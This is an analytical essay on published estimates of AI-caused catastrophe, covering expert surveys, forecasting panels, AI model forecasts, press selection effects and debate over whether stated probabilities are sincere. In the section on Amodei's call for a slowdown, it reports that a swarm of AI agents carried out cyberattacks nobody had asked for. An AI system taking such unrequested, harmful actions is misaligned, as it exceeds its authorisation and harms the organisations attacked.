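Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe, but surveys can show how typical the famous forecasts are. Journalists mostly quote probabilities from a dozen or so well-known people. Thousands of less famous researchers have answered surveys, and most of them give much lower probabilities.

### What well-known figures have said

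Scribner (2026) collected several of these estimates for Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a longer list. The table adds two recent estimates by company researchers, taken from Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*) and The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

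| Person | Chance | Date | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Listed in 2026 | "Doom" | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Listed in 2025 | "Doom" | None |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | Listed in 2025 | "Doom" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | "Doom" | None |
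| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | 2026 | Human extinction | None |
| An Anthropic safety researcher | Over 10% | 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Listed in 2025 | "Doom" | None |

The Anthropic researcher's estimate is the only one here that anybody could eventually score, because the others lack a defined event, a deadline, or both. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

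Reports differ on what Amodei's 25 percent refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) calls it the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Scribner gives 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome", which is closer to what he said. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly". The 10 to 25 percent range comes from a 2023 interview, where it referred to something going catastrophically wrong for civilization, including through people misusing AI or countries fighting over it. Many such outcomes would leave most people alive, so Amodei's probability of extinction is presumably below 25 percent.

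Hinton's estimate varies too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 percent. He has given that figure as his own impression, and a lower one after allowing for the views of people who disagree. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Three sources give Yampolskiy's probability of catastrophe as 99.99, 99.9 and 99 percent. The implied chance of avoiding catastrophe is a hundred times larger at 99 percent than at 99.99 percent. LeCun's figure may not be his own. He tends to make comparisons, such as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", so whoever compiled the list may have supplied the number. Yudkowsky's figure may be conditional on someone building superhuman AI, since the title of his 2025 book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who believed that and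 also expected governments to ban the technology could give a low overall probability.

The lists also contain numbers copied from one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Wikipedia and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites Wikipedia. Finding the same number in three places is therefore weak evidence that it is right or current.

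### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take the 2023 survey, and 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid participants.

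One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey put this version to a random subset of respondents, and 1,321 answered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that across several questions of this kind, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

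AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey round, from 2024. More than half of the researchers reportedly gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, which would put the median at 10 percent or higher. The increase may be small, because the median for one version of the question was already 10 percent in 2023. The 2024 answers are also about two years old, and AI has advanced quickly since.

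*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports critics' complaints that the AI Impacts survey leads people toward alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders who worry about existential risk, and that its survey left out conferences on AI ethics.

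Dietterich's refusal shows how a survey can lose skeptics. But about 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so the questions don't seem to have driven many people away. AI Impacts also looked separately at people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, which is good evidence that the overall median isn't simply the opinion of safety enthusiasts who were keen to answer. That doesn't make 5 percent a good forecast, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are mostly guessing.

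*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than requesting probabilities. The researchers emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered this question, about 3 percent named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or jobs (7 percent).

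Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are a clear corrective to media hype. They do show that most researchers don't worry about extinction first, but that is consistent with a median probability of 5 percent. Someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4 percent named alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want and stay under their control), and 1 percent named disempowerment. Some of these people may have had catastrophe in mind.

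AI Impacts criticizes this survey for its low response rate, which it puts at 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but they count everyone who started the survey, including people whose answers they didn't use.

Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But that question was about policy, and a person could support a slowdown because they worry about jobs or because they consider a 2 percent risk of extinction unacceptably high.

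*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows that agreement with a statement about AI risk can be a poor guide to the probability a person would give. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and often reads about people who put it at 50 percent could reasonably hold both views.

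Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Only 21 percent of the whole sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to learn about them, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

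### Forecasting panels, safety leaders and AI models

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose capability forecasts Todd scored, gives some of the lowest recent estimates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill at least 10 percent of the world's population. They put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

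People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. The median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger risk.

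The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI systems. Each week, several leading models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On September 10, 2026, four models forecast roughly the same event the experts were asked about, and their median probability was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5 percent. When each model assumed faster AI progress than it expected, the combined forecast for 2030 was 1.42 times as high, about 0.7 percent.

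In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, which is a reason to take these numbers seriously. But as with human forecasters, good scores on other questions are weak evidence of accuracy about catastrophe. The models may also have been exposed to the surveys and famous quotations described here, in which case their forecasts aren't independent of them.

| Group | Event | By | Typical answer |
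|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
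| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |

### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement exists because the estimates are for different events. Suppose someone thinks that by 2100 there is a 3 percent chance that AI kills everyone, a 4 percent chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, an 8 percent chance that people permanently lose control to AI without mass deaths, and a 10 percent chance of some smaller disaster. With these same beliefs, this person would answer 3 percent if asked about extinction, 7 percent if asked the expert panel's question, 11 percent if asked AI Impacts' question, and 25 percent if asked whether things will go very badly.

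The word "catastrophic" can cover an even wider range of outcomes. Scribner's article includes a chart from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent on average. That is about 70 times the expert panel's 0.3 percent for a similar period. The two groups may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that most of the 272 experts were thinking of harm that would kill far fewer than 800 million people.

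Deadlines matter almost as much. The expert panel's forecast is about 17 times higher for 2100 than for 2030. A news story that contrasts "0.3 percent" with "25 percent" may be comparing a forecast for the next few years with one for all future time.

Different groups give very different answers even to similarly worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event, or to make AI risk their career, are more likely to be worried about it, so the safety leaders' 25 percent can't be taken as the view of experts in general. But the safety leaders have also studied the question more than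 most researchers, so their opinion could still be better informed.

The framing of the question has the largest effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When the institute asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to about 1 in 30 million. Many people apparently say "5 percent" to mean "unlikely", although the examples may have pulled the second answer too low. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who use probabilities more often, but some of their answers of 1 or 5 percent could also mean "not very likely".

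### How selection changes the average

Quoted probabilities would be higher than typical ones even if every expert answered the same question sincerely. In this hypothetical example, 100 experts give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and the press quotes the more worried experts more often.

| Probability | Experts | Quotations per expert | Total quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1 | 60 |
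| 10% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The experts' mean is 10.6 percent. The mean of the quotations is

$$\frac{60(1) + 25(10) + 30(30) + 50(90)}{165} \approx 34.6 \text{ percent}.$$

The five most worried experts supply 30 percent of the quotations. Although every quotation is accurate, the median probability rises from 1 percent among the experts to 10 percent among the quotations.

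Real lists show a gap of about this size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 11 people. Their mean is about 41 percent and their median is 20 percent, if we use the midpoint of any range and the stated limit where the list gives only "above" or "below". Among the researchers in the 2023 survey, the mean estimate was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent. Selection probably explains much of this difference, but maybe not all of it, because the people on the list weren't all talking about the same event.

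### Whom the press quotes about AI

The quotation rates in the example are invented, but real press coverage is at least as uneven. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions in 114 major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned scholars received 77 percent of the mentions in Britain and 70 percent in the United States. In each country, those ten averaged more than 30 times as many mentions as the other 140, and more than half of the scholars had no mentions.

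The press mentioned scholars with ties to industry more often, but being highly cited by other academics made no detectable difference. Scholars with these ties made up 16 percent of the sample but received 65 percent of the mentions. This may be partly because large companies have publicity departments that send stories to journalists, and partly because the companies hire people who are already famous.

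Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to people who speak well and give usable quotes quickly. One said broadcasters stick with a plausible speaker "for maybe too long". Some admitted reusing quotations from other articles, so a single interview can produce many mentions. A number such as "25 percent" is especially easy to reuse because it fits in a headline and can be quoted without any explanation the speaker gave.

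This study counted names rather than opinions, so it doesn't show that the press prefers alarming forecasts. It also ended three years before ChatGPT made AI a major news subject. If the favored scholars had been unusually calm about AI, the same concentration would have made the quoted numbers too low. The evidence that alarm attracts coverage is more anecdotal. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 24 million views within about two days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) then gathered warnings from nine experts, but it doesn't report how many other experts share their views.

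The survey median of 5 percent made headlines in January 2024, so anyone following the subject closely could have seen a more typical number. But coverage of a survey lasts a few days, while journalists can call a famous researcher whenever AI is in the news.

The press also quotes confident denials, which are extreme too. LeCun's reported figure of less than 0.01 percent is less than 1/500 of the median researcher's 5 percent, and Scribner's article places his view next to Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Quoting both doesn't cancel out the effect of selection, although it may look balanced. Suppose five of the 60 experts in the imaginary group who say 1 percent say 0 instead, and the press quotes them ten times as often too. The mean of the quotations falls only from 35 to 27 percent, because a denial is one point below the most common answer while a forecast of 90 percent is 89 points above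 it. Just over half of the quotations now come from the ten experts at the two extremes, so the audience hears a debate between near-certain doom and no danger at all, though most of the 100 hold neither view.

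## Whether stated AI catastrophe probabilities are beliefs or signals

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate, not fake. He also complained that researchers who could see the danger kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

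Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he considered the current risks low.

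That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons, neither of which depends on a probability of extinction. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed first putting outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, then having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

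Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Other AI researchers backed the extinction warning, and the Pentagon rejected it (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Several critics thought the industry was promoting itself. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Marx (2026) said in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such predictions attract press coverage and impress investors. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

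### What a number could signal

These critics have one kind of signaling in mind, but a speaker could use a probability to send other messages, some of which a lower number would convey better.

| Message | Effect on the number | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The product is powerful | Higher | Employees give higher numbers than similar outsiders, and lower ones after they leave and sell their shares |
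| The speaker belongs to a group | Closer to the group's usual number | The same person gives different numbers to different audiences |
| The danger deserves action | Higher, but short of 100 percent | Campaigners give higher numbers in public than they use in their own plans |
| The speaker is sober | Lower | People give higher numbers anonymously than under their own names |
| The business is safe | Lower | Companies give customers and regulators lower numbers than they use internally |

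A campaigner has reason to stop short of 100 percent, because campaigning would be pointless if catastrophe were certain. An AI company may prefer a number high enough that its product doesn't sound ordinary but low enough that it can still justify building it, such as 10 or 20 percent. But plenty of people with nothing to sell also give those estimates, so the number alone is not evidence of a commercial motive.

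A critic can find a self-interested motive behind almost any stated probability. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Critics could say he is reassuring people to help his business, but if he gave a high number, they could say he was advertising. An accusation of signaling is testable only if the critic specifies in advance which way the speaker's interests push the number and when they should push hardest.

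If a company's employees expressed more alarm shortly before it sold shares to the public, that would fit the advertising explanation, but such timing is hard to interpret. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in 2026 just as AI progress was speeding up, and faster progress could also have made its employees more worried.

Listeners may also misread what a stated probability signals. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would want a number about a thousand times smaller before calling anyone a techno-optimist.

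### The case that the warnings are advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, and doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Coxon had insisted that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that real risks are compatible with the rewards of a trillion-dollar stock market launch. AI companies have to persuade investors that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that could end civilization could presumably also handle routine office work such as answering emails.

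Serazio also notes that the alarm is not new. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. Warnings therefore don't necessarily scare investors away, but we can't conclude that they attract investors, because AI also became much more useful during those years.

*AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a disagreement among TechCrunch's editors over whether AI companies' doomsday warnings reflect real worry or are a way of showing off. Kirsten Korosec thought that companies' stories about uncontrollable models might be an unintentional way of showing off, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked more like companies failing to understand their own models than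 like carefully packaged publicity.

Even if Serazio is right that the warnings are useful to AI companies, the speakers may still believe them. An employee who believes the probability of catastrophe is 12 percent and says so isn't making a strategic forecast, even if the statement raises the company's value. The company may still influence what the public hears by letting such an employee speak freely or by hiring people who already think AI will be extremely powerful.

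Hubinger's post does not read like deliberate advertising. A company that wanted to impress customers would say that its technology was dangerous only in others' hands, but Hubinger said that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) points out that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention and to improve their reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising whichever of his forecasts had succeeded. Harford also tells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France had decided to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a good reason to keep him alive.

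Harford describes people's exchange of P(doom) estimates as a ritual. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, writing that in the AI safety community, claiming a high P(doom) seems to have become a way to show one's identity and commitment to the cause. They offer this as an impression, without data. Some members of that community make the same complaint, and say that people on both sides dismiss anyone whose number is too far from their own. If that is true, newcomers have a reason to move their stated numbers closer to those of the people they want to talk to.

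### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the accusations against the companies are clearly false. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) addresses three supposed motives: making the product sound impressive, distracting from the harm AI already does, and regulatory capture. In regulatory capture, the most popular of the three, big companies encourage rules that would keep out their competitors.

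Alexander first argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of mostly academic researchers. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He also lists prominent people who left AI companies and remained worried, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. Christiano later estimated a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

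This is good evidence that people don't need a financial interest in AI to fear it. It doesn't show that outsiders are equally worried, because the survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment, while Hubinger meant everyone dying within ten years. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger would have to answer at least 10 percent in the survey, but someone could answer 10 percent and still think Hubinger far too pessimistic. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 5 percent.

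Alexander's list of former employees has a different weakness, because people who leave an AI company out of fear of extinction often say so, while those who leave unworried have no reason to. The list shows that some people keep warning after they leave, but not that former employees in general are as worried as current ones. A fairer test would be to ask company researchers, former employees and academics the same question in one survey.

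The second argument is that AI company leaders were giving these warnings long before they had companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. The plan Amodei published in 2026 is quite similar.

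Amodei's interest in the subject in 2013 is hard to explain as a way to raise the value of a company he would found years later. His long-standing support for cooperation also makes it less likely that he invented the 2026 plan to protect Anthropic's position. But he could sincerely believe in the danger and still round his probabilities up or down. The early statements that Alexander quotes contain no probabilities, so they can't show whether Amodei's later figures are higher or lower than what he believed before he had a company.

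Early belief may also explain why he leads an AI company. People who thought in 2013 that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity had an unusually strong reason to work on it, while those who expected little from it worked on other things. The heads of AI companies may therefore be sincere and still be more worried than most experts.

Amodei's plan would not hurt Anthropic much, either. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A limit on everyone's progress could even help the companies already ahead. Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company is a bigger concession, because it doesn't depend on rivals doing the same.

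Third, Alexander points to people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Alexander says Coxon also probably gave up millions. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

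Coxon's sacrifice is fairly strong evidence that he is sincere, because someone who only wanted to raise Anthropic's value would have waited two months. He still has a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too. He also gained a very large audience, but few people would give up a well-paid career for an audience if they didn't believe what they were saying.

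Sacrifices are much weaker evidence of the exact probability a person believes. One person might refuse to help build something because they saw a 2 percent chance that it would kill everyone, and another because they saw a 50 percent chance, but both would give up the same shares. Coxon's resignation also can't confirm Hubinger's number, since Hubinger kept his job. And people have made large sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be wrong, so a sincere forecast can still be inaccurate.

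Alexander adds that such a corporate plot would be incredibly dumb. Korosec, by contrast, thinks investors may now take the danger as a sign of technical leadership, though she accepts that they would traditionally value a company less if its product might kill its customers. Comparing share prices before and after such warnings could help settle this, though other AI news often arrives at the same time.

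### Named and anonymous estimates

Anonymity removes several motives for signaling at once. Someone whose name won't appear can't impress colleagues or look sober, and can do little to advertise an employer. (Anonymous respondents can still exaggerate in order to raise a survey's average, so anonymity doesn't remove the wish to make others act.)

Critics of AI companies expect public numbers to be too high, while people who worry about AI have often suspected they are too low. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and published the answers without names. For one question, the 44 people who replied estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Their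 median estimate was 30 percent and the mean was about 40 percent.

In the online discussion that followed, one reader compared these answers with about 15 earlier estimates, many by named people at the same organizations, and found that the survey's answers were roughly the fourth highest. Participants suggested that people hold back in public because someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. Pessimists might also fear causing a panic or being blamed for one. One participant had noticed that they gave unusually low probabilities of powerful AI arriving early when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

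The same reader noted that three earlier surveys were also anonymous but had produced lower numbers, so anonymity couldn't be the whole reason the new survey's numbers were high.

Estimates depend a lot on who answers. In 2020, an anonymous survey asked 75 people about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent. That mean was 17 percentage points lower than in a later anonymous survey, although the 2020 question covered more kinds of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, and some respondents to the two surveys came from the same organizations.

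Part of this gap came from MIRI's own staff. They made up 19 percent of the people who gave an affiliation in the 2021 survey, but only 2 percent in the 2020 one. In 2021, the MIRI group's mean was 80 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for people who named another affiliation. If each group's average stayed the same and only MIRI's share changed, the overall mean would be

$$0.19(80) + 0.81(27.8) \approx 38 \text{ percent}$$

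with the 2021 mix, and about 29 percent with the 2020 mix. A handful of people from one institute could therefore account for about half of the gap. The form of the questions may explain some of the rest. The 2020 survey offered a list of possible answers, with 14 below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

These differences are large enough to hide any plausible effect of anonymity. Comparisons of economists' forecasts had a similar problem, since Lamont's survey of named forecasters and Stark's anonymous one differed in their questions and participants.

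The 2021 survey does offer a hint about the badge of membership. In 2017, its author had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a statement similar to the one in the survey. Of the 19 respondents from those organizations, 11 (58 percent) did. The sample is small, and opinions may have changed in four years. But the gap is also what we would expect if the most worried members of a community talk the most, so that even insiders overestimate how worried their colleagues are.

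A randomized experiment could settle whether experts' stated probabilities are beliefs or signals. Researchers would recruit a large group of AI experts willing to answer with or without their names, then randomly assign each to one condition. The experts would have to agree before being assigned, because otherwise those with embarrassing numbers might drop out of the named group. A third group could give answers that only their colleagues would see. If experts raise their numbers to fit in with colleagues and lower them to look sober in public, the third group should give the highest numbers and the publicly named group the lowest.

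The experiment would need many people because opinions about AI risk vary widely. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, each group would need about 400 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. If the 44 people from the 2021 survey were split into two groups, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI. Even a good one would mostly cover ordinary researchers, who haven't published a probability. Amodei and Yudkowsky have well-known positions to defend, and they might give the same answers in an anonymous questionnaire as they have in public.

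### What a sincere number conveys

Amanda Shendruk, a data journalist, thinks the public should ignore P(doom) even when the speaker is sincere. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), she calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that an expert's reputation gives the number an authority that no data support. Details are also easily lost when these forecasts are repeated. She quotes Hubinger correctly as saying "within the next decade", but then restates his claim as a greater than 10 percent chance "by 2030". If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 3 or 4 percentage points of it would fall by 2030, depending on whether that year is included.

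Yudkowsky also dislikes P(doom). In 2008 he advised against turning non-numerical judgments into what look like probabilities. He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Answers such as "none" or "a worldwide ban" reveal a good deal about how people think the danger works.

His question has its own problems, since several policies may work, or none may work without others, and most reduce a risk without eliminating it. But it deals with a serious ambiguity in P(doom). One person may give a low number because they think advanced AI is easy to control, and another because they think it is so dangerous that governments will surely restrict it. If politicians take the second person's number as reassurance, they may decide not to impose the restrictions it depends on.

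Defenders of P(doom) don't claim that it is very informative. The host of a debate show about AI risk, who asks every guest for the number, estimates that the answer carries about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That bit separates guests who answer between 10 and 90 percent from those who are confident one way or the other, and more than a third of guests are in the second group. If exactly a third were, the distinction would carry 0.92 bits, close to the host's estimate. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90 percent and the policy analyst Dean Ball said less than 0.1 percent, and the host thought this difference largely explained their disagreement about policy.

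If the number is that coarse, shading it slightly, such as saying 40 percent when you believe 30, does little harm. Shading matters more near a boundary that listeners care about, such as 10 percent. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" tells listeners only that he is above that boundary, and is consistent with a private belief of either 11 percent or 60 percent.

A number can also be more informative than a word. Some safety researchers seem cheerful and describe the risk only as "high", a word a climate scientist might also use for global warming. A listener who asks for a percentage may learn that the researcher expects most people alive today to die because of AI.

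*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the number mainly as a way to start a conversation. It proposes asking people who work on making AI more capable for their estimates. An answer below 1 percent would suggest that the person was unfamiliar with the arguments, or "maybe dumb in some ways". If the answer were 80 percent, both people could skip the basics and discuss what to do. The author's own estimate is about 80 percent, which the author admits is poorly calibrated.

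This is a reasonable way to find out where to begin, but it also gives people a motive to signal. An employee who has studied the arguments carefully and believes 0.5 percent would have to give a higher number to avoid being taken for a beginner. Used this way, the question tests agreement with the questioner as much as knowledge.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the use of these probabilities in policy. Governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, so a forecaster must be able to explain the number. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of smaller impacts with physics. There is no comparable history or reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates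 as guesses.

They also argue that we can't use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whose guess to trust, because forecasters can greatly overestimate rare events with no noticeable effect on their scores. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a trillion questions to be reasonably sure that the more accurate one would get the better Brier score.

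That number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and all the questions were about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, about 800 would be enough. On each question, the cautious forecaster's expected score is worse by

$$(0.01 - p)^2,$$

where *p* is the true probability. This is tiny, but the forecasters face the same luck, so most of the noise cancels out. Overestimating rare events is therefore possible to detect, provided that somebody asks many questions about rare events. Harford makes a related point about the Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasts, which include smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths. Some of these may happen often enough to score. Skill at predicting them still might not carry over to extinction.

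Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies, such as restricting AI development, that are attractive only if the risk is urgent and serious. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and people who agree about the evidence could still disagree about it.

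Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed in 2026 that experts express their uncertainty with more than one number. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. But it could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen could all be blank or all have stars.

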